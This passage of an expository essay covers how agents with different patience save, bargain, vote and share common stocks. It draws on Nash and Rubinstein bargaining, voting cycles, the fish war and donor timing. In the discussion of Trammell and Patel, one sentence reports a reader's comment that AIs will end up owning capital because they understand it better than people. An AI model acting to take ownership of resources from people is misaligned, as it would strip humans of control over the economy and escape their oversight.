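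In Hayashi's own model, people can spend money on becoming more patient, for example through education. Those who start with enough patience and capital invest in both and grow richer, while the others let their patience decay and lose what they have. Society again divides into two classes, but starting wealth now helps determine who belongs to each. Several of the studies that Hayashi cites find that more educated or wealthier people tend to be more patient. This favours the models in which inequality reinforces itself, although it is hard to tell how much of the link comes from wealth increasing patience rather than the reverse.

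Some taxes can stop the concentration of wealth. In the running example, a flat tax on returns slows both accounts equally and leaves their ratio rising by 36% per period, unless the government hands the proceeds back to the members. A progressive tax takes a higher share of the return from larger accounts, so the patient member's account stops growing when the return after tax has fallen to 5.3%. A member with a factor of 0.90 stops at a smaller account, where the return after tax is 11%, and so keeps some wealth permanently. The member with a factor of 0.70 would need a subsidy on small accounts to keep any, because even the untaxed return of 20% is too low. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each shift their economy from ownership by the most patient to ownership by a wider group. A tax on wages can do this by reducing saving, which keeps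 the return on capital high enough for less patient people to save.

When returns are risky, members also need to invest well. Consider a gamble that multiplies whatever is staked on it by 2.2 or by 0.4, with equal probability. It earns 30% on average, but one gain and one loss leave only 88% of the original sum. A member who stakes everything each time will almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the long run. The wealth of a member who stakes about 42% each time and keeps the rest in cash typically grows by 6% per period. The 42% stake follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. A patient member who takes far too much risk, or far too little, can fall behind someone who saves less.

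*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies this reasoning to a future where machines can do all work. People without capital would then no longer earn a significant share of income through wages, and a shortage of workers would no longer lower the return on capital, much as in the running example. Trammell and Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. To prevent this, they favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that capital cannot move away. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dos Capital*, objects that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false. One such assumption may be that people will keep owning the capital. A reader commenting below the essay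 argues that AIs will end up owning it because they will understand its new forms better than people do. The theory of saving cannot settle that dispute because it assumes that no member can take from another's account.

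## Members who bargain over a joint plan

Members who jointly own a stock that they can't split into accounts must agree on how to use it. The simplest arrangement gives each of them a veto. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza they share and the other wants mushrooms. Both would accept either topping in place of plain cheese, but each vetoes a swap away from their favorite, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it with the same pizza but less money. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle.

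A committee whose members each have a veto makes a shared sacrifice only if its least patient member agrees. The member with a discount factor of 0.70 would veto the offer described earlier, of 2 units of utility in five periods for 1 unit now. But the most patient member can also veto any proposal to consume more now and less later. The outcome therefore depends on what the committee does by default. If it has always consumed a fixed share of its stock between 5% and 30%, it will stay at that share, because the most patient member vetoes any higher share and the least patient member vetoes any lower one.

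### Giving up a veto in exchange for another

Wentworth later abandoned the view that such a committee wastes nothing. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that members with vetoes can usually do better by agreeing in advance not to use some of them. Suppose John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any offer to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up that veto, they will sometimes move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

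The exchange could still be bad for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy. The members can correct for this by letting chance decide whether each veto lapses, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is that they sometimes have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits both.

The same kind of contract works for investment. The offer that Constantine and Patience both welcomed earlier, with their discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, can be split into two changes:

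| Change | Worth to Constantine | Worth to Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 42 today, lose 70 tomorrow | +7 | −14 |
| Lose 60 tomorrow, gain 100 the day after | −5 | +16 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If they vote on the changes separately, Patience vetoes the first and Constantine the second, but they both want the two changes together. The essay concludes that members will keep making such contracts until the composite acts on a single ranking of outcomes, unless bargaining breaks down or they disagree about which offers are likely to come. It adds that when values change with time, the members may have to commit to a policy, not just a fixed ranking. This applies to members with different discount factors, because their contract has to specify who gets their way at each date.

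### Trading early consumption for late consumption

The gains can be large when the members consume privately. Suppose they receive one unit per period forever, cannot store it, and value each unit equally however many they get. An equal split gives each member half of what the whole flow would be worth to them, but they can do better by taking turns.

| Impatient member takes | Worth to the impatient member | Worth to the patient member |
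|---|---|---|
| half of every period | 50% | 50% |
| the first 2 periods | 51% | 90% |
| the first 5 periods | 83% | 77% |
| the first 10 periods | 97% | 60% |

Each percentage is a share of the whole flow's value to that member. The first two periods are worth 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 to the impatient member, out of a total of 3.33. The patient member loses 1.95 out of 20 by giving up those periods.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players with different discount factors who play the same game repeatedly can usually trade payoffs across time to reach results that no mixture of single-period outcomes could give them. Fujishige and Chen (2013) showed that in nearly all such games a longer horizon widens the range of possible results. A contract that permanently fixes the members' shares prevents these trades, and Houba and Wen (2006),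 in *Different Time Preferences and Non-Stationary Contracts in Negotiations*, found that contracts with changing terms strictly dominate it.

According to Houba and Wen (2011), in *Extreme equilibria in the negotiation model with different time preferences*, even a delay in reaching agreement can be efficient. If the impatient member does well while the talks continue, and the patient member does well out of the eventual agreement, the delay lets them trade earlier gains for later ones. This is surprising because bargainers who foresee the settlement would seem to gain by settling at once.

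### Nash's bargain and geometric rationality

Many of these trades are better for both members than an equal split, so the members still have to choose among them. John Nash's solution is to choose the plan that maximises the product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the values of the fallback. If the fallback is an equal split, giving the impatient member the first two periods produces gains of 0.01 and 0.40, and a product of only 0.004. Giving them the first five produces gains of 0.33 and 0.27, and a product of 0.091. The best plan gives the impatient member five periods and about a quarter of the sixth, which is worth 84% to that member and 76% to the patient one. If the members would get nothing without an agreement, the impatient member takes exactly six periods.

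The solution does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility. Multiplying one member's utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten for every plan, so the same plan still comes first. If a household adds up utilities instead, its plan can change with the scale. In the running example, it consumed 8.6% of its stock under one scale and 17.5% under another. Nash's rule requires choosing a fallback instead of a scale, which is often easier to settle by looking at what would happen if the members failed to agree.

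*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with the Kelly rule for dividing wealth between a gamble and cash, among other techniques, because they tend to maximise a geometric average, which multiplies quantities where an ordinary average adds them. Suppose two members want things that exclude each other, one gets their way with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and the fallback is that both get nothing. The sum of their prospects is the same whatever p is, but the product p(1 − p) is highest when p is a half. *unpacking geometric rationality* stresses that this preference for mixtures accounts for much of the method's benefit, and that it requires the members to agree on a policy instead of a single action. Members who differ in patience can often share by taking turns, without leaving anything to chance.

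### Bargaining once or every period

If the members strike Nash's bargain once and carry it out, their plan is time consistent. A small change in the plan raises the logarithm of the product by

ΔU₁/(U₁ − d₁) + ΔU₂/(U₂ − d₂)

No possible change to the best plan makes this positive, so the plan also maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with each member's weight inversely proportional to their gain. The members will carry out the plan if these weights then shift over time as they did for the twins.

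In the flow example, the patient member never consumes anything if the members reopen the bargain each period. Whenever they bargain, Nash's rule gives the impatient member the next five periods and part of a sixth, so the impatient member always consumes the current unit.

The example with a stock of 100 is a milder case. Suppose the members share their consumption and, without an agreement, the household will every day recalculate its plan with equal weights and consume 8.6% of the stock. A single Nash bargain gives the patient member a starting weight of about 0.24, and the household consumes 13.6% of its stock in the first period and 5.6% in period 10. The bargain benefits the patient member as much as an 8% larger stock would under the fallback, and the impatient member as much as a 15% larger one.

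If the members reopen the bargain each period, the patient member's weight returns to 0.24 every time, and the household never consumes less than 13.6%. The patient member is then as badly off as if they had refused to bargain and lost 46% of the stock. A patient member who foresees this will refuse, because with this fallback any fixed share other than 8.6% makes one of the members worse off. Marín-Solano (2022) notes in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency* that members who foresee their later decisions but keep their weights constant can similarly end up with a lower joint payoff than if they had not cooperated.

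### Sorger's repeated bargain over a productive stock

Repeated bargaining can still help both members if the fallback is bad enough. In 2006, the economist Gerhard Sorger modelled people who jointly own a productive asset and strike a new Nash bargain over their private consumption in every period. If they fail to agree, each takes what they like from the asset for one period, and then they bargain again. In each negotiation, they anticipate both this fallback and the bargains that will follow.

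Under Sorger's rule, the impatient member in the running example would take 29% of the stock this period without an agreement, and the patient member would take 3.6%. When they agree, the impatient member takes 23% and the patient member 1.1%. The stock then shrinks by 9% per period, compared with 19% if they never agreed.

The patient member accepts so little because a smaller stock would hurt them for a long time. The impatient member cares much less about this lasting harm, and so can demand a lot in return for restraint. The arrangement is better for both members than permanent disagreement, but only slightly better for the impatient one.

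It is also far more wasteful than a single settlement. The impatient member ends up as well off as if they owned a separate account of 93, and the patient member as if they owned one of 0.3. If they had divided the stock of 100 into accounts of 93 and 7 at the start, the impatient member would have lost nothing and the patient member would have had 7 instead of the equivalent of 0.3.

*A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2021) extends Sorger's solution to continuous time. In this setting, a disagreement lasts only an instant because the members can begin new talks at once.

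### Offers and counteroffers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game describes how the members reach agreement, which Nash's rule does not. Two people divide something worth 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts or waits one round and makes a counteroffer. They take turns making offers until someone accepts, and each discounts what they get by their own factor for every round of delay.

Let x be the patient member's share when that member proposes, and y the patient member's share when the impatient member proposes. A proposer offers just enough to make the other willing to accept. The patient member could reject an offer and get x a round later, so

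y = 0.95x

The impatient member could likewise reject an offer and get 1 − y a round later, so

1 − x = 0.70 × (1 − y)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1 − x = 0.70 − 0.665x, so x = 0.30/0.335, or 0.896, and y is 0.851. The patient member therefore gets about 90% if it offers first and 85% if it offers second. If the rounds are very short, it hardly matters who offers first, and the patient member gets about 87%.

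Patience helps a member in Rubinstein's bargaining game but hurts in Sorger's model. Flamini (2020), in *Divide and Invest*, attributes the disadvantage in Sorger's model to the members' ability to consume as much as they wish while they disagree, which lets the impatient member threaten delay to get a better deal. In Rubinstein's game nobody consumes anything until they agree, and the impatient member finds it hardest to wait.

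In Flamini's model, two parties alternate offers, as in Rubinstein's, over both how much to invest and how to divide the rest for consumption. After each agreement, the capital stock produces a new surplus and they bargain again. While they disagree, nobody consumes and the stock stays intact. The more patient party usually claims the larger share of consumption, but not when capital is very productive and production takes much longer than a round of bargaining. In one example, once the stock can grow by about 70% or more between agreements, the patient party claims less than the impatient one would. The patient party wants to invest so much more that they have to offer the other more consumption to get their consent.

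Investment can also replace such a payment. Under some conditions, a proposer can consume everything that the two do not invest. The other party agrees to consume nothing today because they will make the next proposal, and the investment gives them a larger surplus to divide. When the parties are very different, making the impatient one slightly more patient can lead both to invest less rather than more, because that party can now hold out for more consumption.

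The parties in Flamini's model carry out their plans because they take later decisions into account when making each one. But when they differ in patience, the result is inefficient because they generally divide consumption at every date. Both could do better if the impatient party did all the consuming for the first several periods and the patient party did all of it after that.

### What keeps the impatient member to the contract

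An impatient member whose turn to consume has passed has no further reason to keep such a contract. If either member in the flow example can insist on an equal split at any time, no trade can be sustained, whatever the discount factors. The impatient member will stay only if the rest of the plan is always worth at least half of the flow to them. At any date, the patient member's valuation of the impatient member's future consumption is a weighted average of the impatient member's own valuations at that date and all later ones. So it must also be at least half, which leaves the patient member with no more than an equal split would give.

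A worse fallback leaves room for some trade. If a quarrel would leave each member with only a fifth of the flow for ever, the impatient member could take the first four periods and then a fifth of every later one. This is worth 81% of the whole flow to the impatient member and 65% to the patient one. An enforceable contract could give them 83% and 77%. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that even as the players become more patient, many trades that both would value above their fallback at the start cannot be sustained without outside enforcement.

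Some trades between patient and impatient players do last in the laboratory. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* reports experiments with repeated coordination games. When players' discount factors differed greatly, the impatient players commonly got the higher payoffs at first and the patient ones later. Even a small difference reduced failures to coordinate, apparently because players took it as a cue for who should go first. Coordination games make such trades easier to sustain, though, because a player who abandons the pattern risks a mismatch that hurts both.

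Members could also threaten to end all cooperation if anyone breaks the contract. Marín-Solano compares this with a threat to stop cooperating only until the next negotiation. The threat of a permanent breakdown can make cooperation worthwhile for every member at every date, but it is credible only if members cannot negotiate again afterwards, since they would all want to. The threat of a temporary breakdown is credible, but it may be too mild, so that some members would still prefer no cooperation at all.

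The veto that stops a committee from investing in the first place can also protect an investment plan once the members have agreed on one. If the plan stays in force until everyone consents to change it, the patient member can block the impatient member's attempts to reopen it. In the single Nash bargain over the stock of 100, the impatient member would prefer to go back to daily recalculation by period 2, and the patient member would refuse. Exponential discounters also won't all turn against an efficient plan later, provided that they have the same options as before, because any change in later consumption that they would all welcome tomorrow is one they would all have welcomed today.

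This works only if neither member can take from the stock without the other's consent. For example, once Constantine has had the 42 units that came with the first change, he will veto the second if he still can, because he would give up 60 and receive 100 a day later, which he values at only 50. He must therefore give up that veto before he receives anything, and someone must be able to hold him to it. Business partners can rely on a court, or avoid the problem by dividing the stock into separate property. A person with competing motives can do neither, and has to rely on whatever they can arrange in advance.

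## A village that votes on how much to save

Members who cannot agree on a contract may still agree to accept the result of a vote. *On Discounting and Voting in a Simple Growth Model* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe, 2015) uses the example of a village that manages a fishing ground in common. The villagers share the catch and decide its size by majority vote. Suppose there are three villagers, with discount factors of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. Suppose first that they have a stock of 100 that does not grow, and that they must use it up over three periods. With logarithmic utility, a villager with discount factor β would like to divide the stock in the proportions 1 : β : β².

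| Member | First period | Second period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (0.95) | 35.06 | 33.30 | 31.64 |
| Middle (0.85) | 38.87 | 33.04 | 28.09 |
| Impatient (0.70) | 45.66 | 31.96 | 22.37 |

### How the middle member's plan loses

If voters have to choose a single number, and each of them likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median voter's favourite beats any other number. This is because the median voter and everyone on one side of them form a majority against any option on the other side. The villagers differ only in patience, so it seems that their preferences should fit this pattern, and most people would expect the middle member's plan to win.

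But a plan involves more than one number, since the villagers can vary consumption in two of the periods independently even when the total is fixed. Pakhnin shows in two steps that no plan can then win against all the others. The first step rules out every plan except the middle member's favourite. Under any other plan, the middle member would like to move some consumption between two neighbouring periods. The impatient member also wants the move if it is to the earlier period, and the patient member does if it is to the later one, so a majority favours the change.

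That plan, however, loses to one that moves 0.1 into the first period and 0.1 into the last, taking 0.2 out of the second. The impatient member likes the extra consumption at the start, the patient member likes the extra consumption at the end, and together they outvote the middle member. If the villagers move a small amount ε each way, a member with factor β gains about

(ε / 38.87) × (1 − β/0.85)²

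This is zero for the middle member and positive for everyone else, whether more or less patient. The same square appeared in the argument against letting Constantine and Patience use their average discount factor.

The formula holds only for very small moves, because each further unit taken from the second period causes a larger loss than the one before. With a move of 0.1, the middle member already loses slightly, and beyond about 0.13 the patient member would vote against the change. The new plan is worth only as much to the impatient member as an extra 0.003% of the stock, and about a tenth of that to the patient member. It still wins because a majority vote doesn't depend on the size of the gains.

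### Voting in circles

The new plan does not settle the matter either. It loses to a third plan, which in turn loses to the middle member's.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Last period | Loses to | Members who prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.87 | 33.04 | 28.09 | B | patient and impatient |
| B | 38.97 | 32.84 | 28.19 | C | middle and impatient |
| C | 38.97 | 32.94 | 28.09 | A | patient and middle |

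Suppose the village votes between two of these plans, and then between the winner and the remaining one. The plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

Boylan and McKelvey (1995), in *Voting over economic plans*, found that this instability is general. If voters with different discount factors can commit themselves for at least three periods, then for every plan there is a small change that a majority prefers. Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey (1996), in *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth*, showed that if a plan is the best one for some discount factor, there is a change to at most three consecutive periods that all voters, or all but one, prefer. The formula above suggests why, since only a voter with exactly that discount factor has nothing to gain. In a village of 1,001 people with different discount factors, 1,000 would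 vote to change the median voter's favourite plan, so even requiring a nine-tenths majority would not protect it.

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over streams leads to cycles whenever no majority of voters share a discount factor. A voter with factor β gives successive periods the weights 1, β, β² and so on. If all the factors are different, no voter's list of weights is a linear combination of the others', so with enough periods one can design two streams that divide the voters in any way. A single member's preferences never cycle, so they cannot describe how the majority votes. If more than half of the voters do share a factor, the vote follows their preferences.

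### Limiting what the village can vote on

One remedy is to restrict the ballot. Beck (1978), in *Social choice and economic growth*, showed that majority voting over growth plans can have a stable outcome. In the procedure that Pakhnin attributes to Beck, each member nominates their favourite plan and the village votes on every pair. The middle member's plan beats both of the others. The impatient member prefers it to the patient member's plan because it provides more consumption early on, and the patient member prefers it to the impatient member's plan. The village is in effect voting on a discount factor, which is a single number, so the median voter's favourite wins.

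The procedure assumes that nobody can propose a compromise such as plan B, even though a majority would prefer it. Borissov and colleagues object that this assumption produces stability only by severely restricting the choice.

Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey reach the same outcome through elections. In each period, two candidates who care only about winning propose that period's consumption, and the villagers choose between them given how they expect later elections to turn out. For any finite number of periods, the only equilibrium is the median voter's favourite plan, which approaches that voter's favourite infinite-horizon plan as the number of periods increases.

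This works because candidates cannot commit to what they will do in later periods. To win a majority for plan B, a candidate would have to offer the impatient member more consumption now and the patient member more later, and nobody would have reason to believe the promise of more later. If candidates can commit for a limited time, the instability returns. Boylan and colleagues find that if candidates then choose plans that minimize the largest possible opposing vote, the result is a political business cycle, in which the economy fluctuates for political reasons. By contrast, a household that adds up its members' utilities afresh each day abandons its plans because it cannot commit.

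### Amounts and shares

Borissov and colleagues consider the candidates an unnecessary complication. In their procedure, the villagers vote directly each period on what share of the stock to consume, taking as given the shares they expect to consume later.

Voting on amounts in the same way would not work. Suppose everyone expects the village to consume 10 in the second period and 80 in the last. That leaves 10 for the first period, and all three members will vote to consume it, because anything left over would go to waste. Their expectations then come true. The same goes for any three amounts that add up to 100, so the vote could produce any plan, and the members' patience would make no difference.

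Now suppose that the villagers expect to consume half of whatever remains in the second period and all the rest in the last. Consuming more today then means consuming less in both later periods, and the members disagree about how much that matters. Each of them wants to consume the share

1 / (1 + β + β²)

which comes to 35.1% for the patient member, 38.9% for the middle one and 45.7% for the impatient one. They are voting on a single number, so the middle member's choice wins. In the second period each member wants to consume 1/(1 + β) of what is left, and the middle member wins again with 54.1%. In the last period everyone votes to consume the remainder. The result is 38.87, 33.04 and 28.09, exactly the plan that lost when the village voted on whole plans.

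The patient and impatient members can no longer combine against it, because the village now votes separately on each half of the change they want. Only the impatient member wants to move consumption from the second period to the first, and only the patient member wants to move it from the second to the last, so each proposal loses two to one. In the same way, Constantine and Patience each vetoed half of an exchange they both wanted as a whole.

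Voting on amounts causes trouble when members treat later amounts as fixed. In *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018), a succession of committees votes on how much of a public asset to consume at each moment. The members foresee that later committees will consume less if less is left, so they face a real choice between present and future consumption, and the median member's favourite plan wins even though the vote is on amounts. A village that votes on shares can get the same result with simpler reasoning, because a fixed share of a smaller stock is a smaller amount.

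Borissov and colleagues prove their result for finite and infinite horizons and for stocks that grow. They assume an odd number of voters who have the same utility function, vote sincerely and correctly foresee the outcome of every later vote. They acknowledge that the foresight assumption is quite restrictive. Without it, each vote still has a clear winner, but the winner need not be the median voter's best share. In the examples here, which use logarithmic utility and a constant growth rate, foresight makes no difference, as was also true for the household that added up its members' utilities.

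### The stock of 100 with a third member

In the running example, the stock grows by 20% per period before consumption. The patient member would consume 5% of it each period, the middle member 15%, and the impatient member 30%. If the three vote on the share each period, they choose 15% every time, and the stock grows by 2% per period after consumption. The table compares this with two households that have the same three members and initially give their utilities equal weight.

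| Arrangement | Share consumed in period 0 | In period 10 | In period 20 | Stock in period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the share each period | 15% | 15% | 15% | 149 |
| Adds up utilities afresh each period | 10% | 10% | 10% | 466 |
| Sets welfare weights once | 10% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 950 |

The village keeps to its plans because the same member, with a single discount factor, decides every vote. This is consistent with Jackson and Yariv's theorem on collective utility functions, which allows the composite to have the same preferences as one member. The deciding member is not the most patient one, who never gains control. Voting leaves the patient member as badly off as if they had sole control but 64% less stock, and the impatient member as badly off as if they had sole control but 21% less.

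The outcome of a majority vote also doesn't depend on how strongly the members feel. The village would make the same choices if the patient member's factor were 0.99 or the impatient member's were 0.10. This is an advantage if members have to report their own patience, because neither the patient nor the impatient member can gain by exaggerating. In the household that adds up utilities afresh, the patient member could get the 5% they want by claiming a factor of 0.98.

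Millner and Heal prove that a majority of members would rather vote, whatever weights such a household uses. With the weights in the table, the middle and impatient members prefer the village's consumption rate of 15% to the household's 10%. If the household first converts its members' utilities to a per-period scale, it consumes 16.7%, and the middle and patient members prefer to vote.

On the per-period scale, voting is better even by the household's own measure. It raises the members' average utility by as much as an 8% larger stock would, since the household consumes more each period than it had earlier planned. With unscaled totals, voting does worse by the household's measure. Millner and Heal make the per-period comparison using the discount rates that economists recommended for public projects in a survey with 180 responses. The median rate was 0.53%, but some high recommendations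 raised the average to 1.15%. With logarithmic utility, the household would use the average rate while a vote would select the median, and the vote gives the better result. For members who are more averse to fluctuations in consumption, whether voting does better depends on the rate of return.

If the members' utility functions differ, the member with the middle discount factor may no longer have the deciding vote. Borissov and colleagues show that when the stock grows at a constant rate, the member who wants the median growth rate can decide instead. Suppose the patient member is extremely reluctant to let consumption vary, with θ = 10 in the family of utility functions introduced earlier. That member wants the stock to grow by only 1.3% per period, while the middle member still wants 2% and the impatient member wants it to shrink by 16%. The most patient member then has the deciding vote,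 and the village saves slightly less than before.

The coalition of patient and impatient members has far more to gain here than it had over three periods. Suppose they could commit the village to a plan that starts with a weight of 0.95 on the impatient member and 0.05 on the patient one, with the weights shifting as they did for the twins. The village would consume 24% of the stock in period 0, 15% in period 5 and about 5% from period 20 on. Compared with always consuming 15%, this plan is as good as a 54% larger stock for the patient member and a 12% larger one for the impatient member, but as bad as losing 12% of the stock for the middle member. By period 3, though, the impatient member would rather vote with the middle member for 15%. A patient member who foresees this has no reason to join the coalition unless the village can commit to the plan.

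Where the stock can be divided, dividing it is better than voting on how much to save. If the villagers consume equal portions of the catch under the vote, giving each of the three an account with a third of the stock would leave the middle member as well off and the other two better off. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* compares voting over plans with efficient allocations of a common asset, and finds that whenever the group can commit itself, it can make some members better off than under voting without making any worse off.

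### Votes that follow wealth, and voters who come and go

The most patient member could still take over if votes depended on wealth. Suppose the villagers also start with equal private accounts, as in the earlier example of separate saving, and their votes on the common stock are proportional to their private wealth. Suppose too that they get utility separately from private and shared consumption, and that nobody saves extra to gain votes. The most patient member's account grows fastest and holds more than half of all private wealth by period 4. From then on, that member wins every vote, and the village's consumption of the common stock drops from 15% to 5%. In a larger village the change would be more gradual, as the deciding vote passed to increasingly patient members.

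*Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) finds a similar effect of ownership for exhaustible resources such as oil. If private owners hold the resource, the most patient people determine the economy's long-run growth rate. If the resource is public property and citizens vote on how fast to extract it, the median voter decides. Pakhnin points out that the long-run interest rate in such economies reflects the patience of the most patient people, so a majority vote on public policy may give less weight to future generations than the market does. The theory may be too pessimistic about real groups, since *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) found that laboratory groups made patient choices when they voted.

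Changes in membership affect how much the village saves if they alter the middle discount factor. If a newcomer with a factor of 0.90 replaces the impatient member, the middle factor rises from 0.85 to 0.90. The village then consumes 10% of the stock instead of the planned 15%, even though the remaining members' discount factors are the same as before. If one very patient person and one very impatient person join, the middle factor and the village's plan stay the same.

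The committees in Millner and Heal's model have all new members at every moment, yet they carry out a single consistent plan, because the members come from a population with a stable distribution of opinions and the model has no chance differences between one committee and the next. Such differences can matter when a committee is small. Suppose the village draws three people at random each period from a large population in which the factors 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 are equally common. The middle factor will be 0.85 only 48% of the time, and 0.95 or 0.70 about 26% of the time each. Consumption will vary between 5%, 15% and 30% of the stock, and in the long run the stock will shrink by about 0.2% per period instead of growing by 2%. A committee of 101 people from the same population would almost always choose 15%.

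## Members who draw on a fishing ground or fund a shared cause without agreeing

The villagers who voted on the size of the catch all kept to the result, but where nobody can enforce a vote or a contract, each member takes what they like. Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied this situation in *The Great Fish War*, with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. In their model, two countries fish the same waters, and each knows that both countries' catches affect how many fish there will be later.

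Donors who support the same cause without coordinating are in a related position. Each values spending on the cause no matter who does it, but keeps a separate fund that the others cannot spend. The patient donor therefore ends up paying for everything, whereas the patient fisher never gains control.

### Taking from one stock

Suppose the two members in the running example fish from a stock of 100 that grows by 20% per period, and each consumes only their own catch. Each expects the other to go on taking a fixed share of the stock. Leaving 1% more fish in the water then raises a member's own catch by 1% in every later period. This is worth β/(1 − β) times as much as a 1% larger catch today. If the stock is k and the other member takes c₂, a member with discount factor β₁ chooses c₁ to maximise

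ln(c₁) + [β₁/(1 − β₁)] × ln(k − c₁ − c₂)

and the best choice is

c₁ = (1 − β₁) × (k − c₂)

Each member therefore takes the same fraction as they would alone, but only of what the other leaves. The patient member takes 5% of what the impatient member leaves, and the impatient member takes 30% of what the patient member leaves. This means that from a stock of 100, the patient member takes 3.6 and the impatient member 28.9. The remaining 67.5 grows to 81, so the stock shrinks by 19% per period. If the patient member stopped fishing, the stock would still shrink by 16%, as it does when the impatient member controls it alone.

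The patient member has little reason to hold back. A fish left in the water becomes 1.2 fish by the next period, but the impatient member takes 28.9% of those, which leaves 0.85. Saving therefore earns the patient member a return of −15% instead of 20%. The impatient member still earns 16% on what they leave, because the patient member takes so little. The patient member's lower return exactly offsets their greater patience, so both catches fall at the same rate, 19% per period, and the impatient member always catches about eight times as much as the patient one.

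Drawing on a shared stock without agreeing is very wasteful here. The impatient member does as well as they would with a separate account of 89, and the patient member does as well as they would with one of 0.11. Dividing the stock into separate accounts of 89 and 11 would leave the impatient member equally well off and make the patient member about a hundred times richer.

Members overfish even if they are equally patient. With M members who share a discount factor β, the total catch is a fraction

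M / (M + β/(1 − β))

of the stock. Two members with a factor of 0.95 take 9.5% between them, although both would be better off taking 5% and sharing it. Four such members take 17.4%, which is enough to make the stock decline. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, extend the formula to members with present bias, who multiply all future utility by an additional factor b. The catch becomes M/(M + bβ/(1 − β)), so two members with a factor of 0.95 and b = 0.5 take as much as four unbiased ones.

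In Levhari and Mirman's own version, growth slows as the stock approaches a natural maximum, and the fish never die out. Suppose each period's stock is the square root of what the members left in the period before, with both measured as fractions of the maximum. The stock settles at 47.5% of the maximum if only the patient member fishes, 35% if only the impatient member does, and 25% if both do. Even after the stock settles at 25%, the impatient member keeps catching more than the patient one.

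### Threats, coalitions and real fisheries

Members can do somewhat better if they base their catches on past catches. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied such strategies to the fish war and gave conditions under which they lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome. In the running example, suppose each member agrees to take a constant share of the stock each period, and both return permanently to unrestricted fishing if either takes more. Of the agreements the impatient member will honour, the best one for the patient member gives the patient member about 1.7% of the stock and the impatient member about 22.6%. The stock then shrinks by 9% per period instead of 19%. This leaves the patient member as well off as with an account of 0.46, which is four times the value of unrestricted fishing but still very little. The threat is weak because most of the harm from a collapse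 comes later, and the impatient member hardly cares about later harm.

Some members could form a coalition that limits its own catch while the others fish freely. Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that when all members have the same discount factor and choose their catches at the same time, no coalition of more than two can last. Each member of a larger coalition would rather leave and benefit while the remaining members limit their catch. Breton and Keoula (2014), in *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, considered two groups with different discount rates. Two members can then form a stable coalition whether or not they are equally patient, but three still cannot.

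Present bias changes this result. Alderborn and Marín-Solano find that a coalition of all members can be stable if the bias is strong enough. This is unexpected because a lower long-run discount factor makes cooperation harder.

Evidence from real fisheries is mixed. Among the studies that Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite, one found that impatient shrimp fishers in Brazil chose equipment more likely to exhaust the fishing grounds. Another found that more impatient fishers in Zanzibar exploited the stock less. This may be because impatient people also invest less in boats and nets, and so catch less. The fish war model leaves out the cost of equipment, so it can't be used to predict which effect will be larger.

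### Two donors and one cause

The economist Philip Trammell found that research on shared causes almost always assumed equally patient donors. In his 2021 paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, donors have different discount rates, and each has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it. All the money goes to a single public good, which all the donors value and none can keep from the others. Each donor's utility in a period depends on the total spent on the good in that period.

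Suppose the members of the running example have funds of 50 each, which grow by 20% per period until spent, and the utility of both is the logarithm of total spending. Suppose also that they commit to their schedules at the same time. A donor who waits t periods has 1.2ᵗ units to spend for each unit saved. If total spending in that period is Xₜ, the donor values the extra spending today at

(1.2β)ᵗ / Xₜ

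A donor gives only in periods when this value is highest. Total spending must therefore change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.70 = 0.84 from one period to the next while the impatient donor gives, and by a factor of 1.14 while the patient donor gives. Spending cannot change by both factors at once, so both donors give in at most one period.

| Period | Impatient donor gives | Patient donor gives | Patient donor's fund before giving |
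|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0 | 124.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.5 | 149.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 252.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 46.7 | 934.8 |

The impatient donor pays for everything in periods 0 to 5 and then has nothing left. The patient donor spends nothing until period 6, then spends 5% of their fund each period. Trammell calls this intertemporal polarization, by analogy with donors who disagree slightly about which of several causes matters most. Those donors often fund entirely different causes, because each leaves the other donor's preferred cause for that donor to fund.

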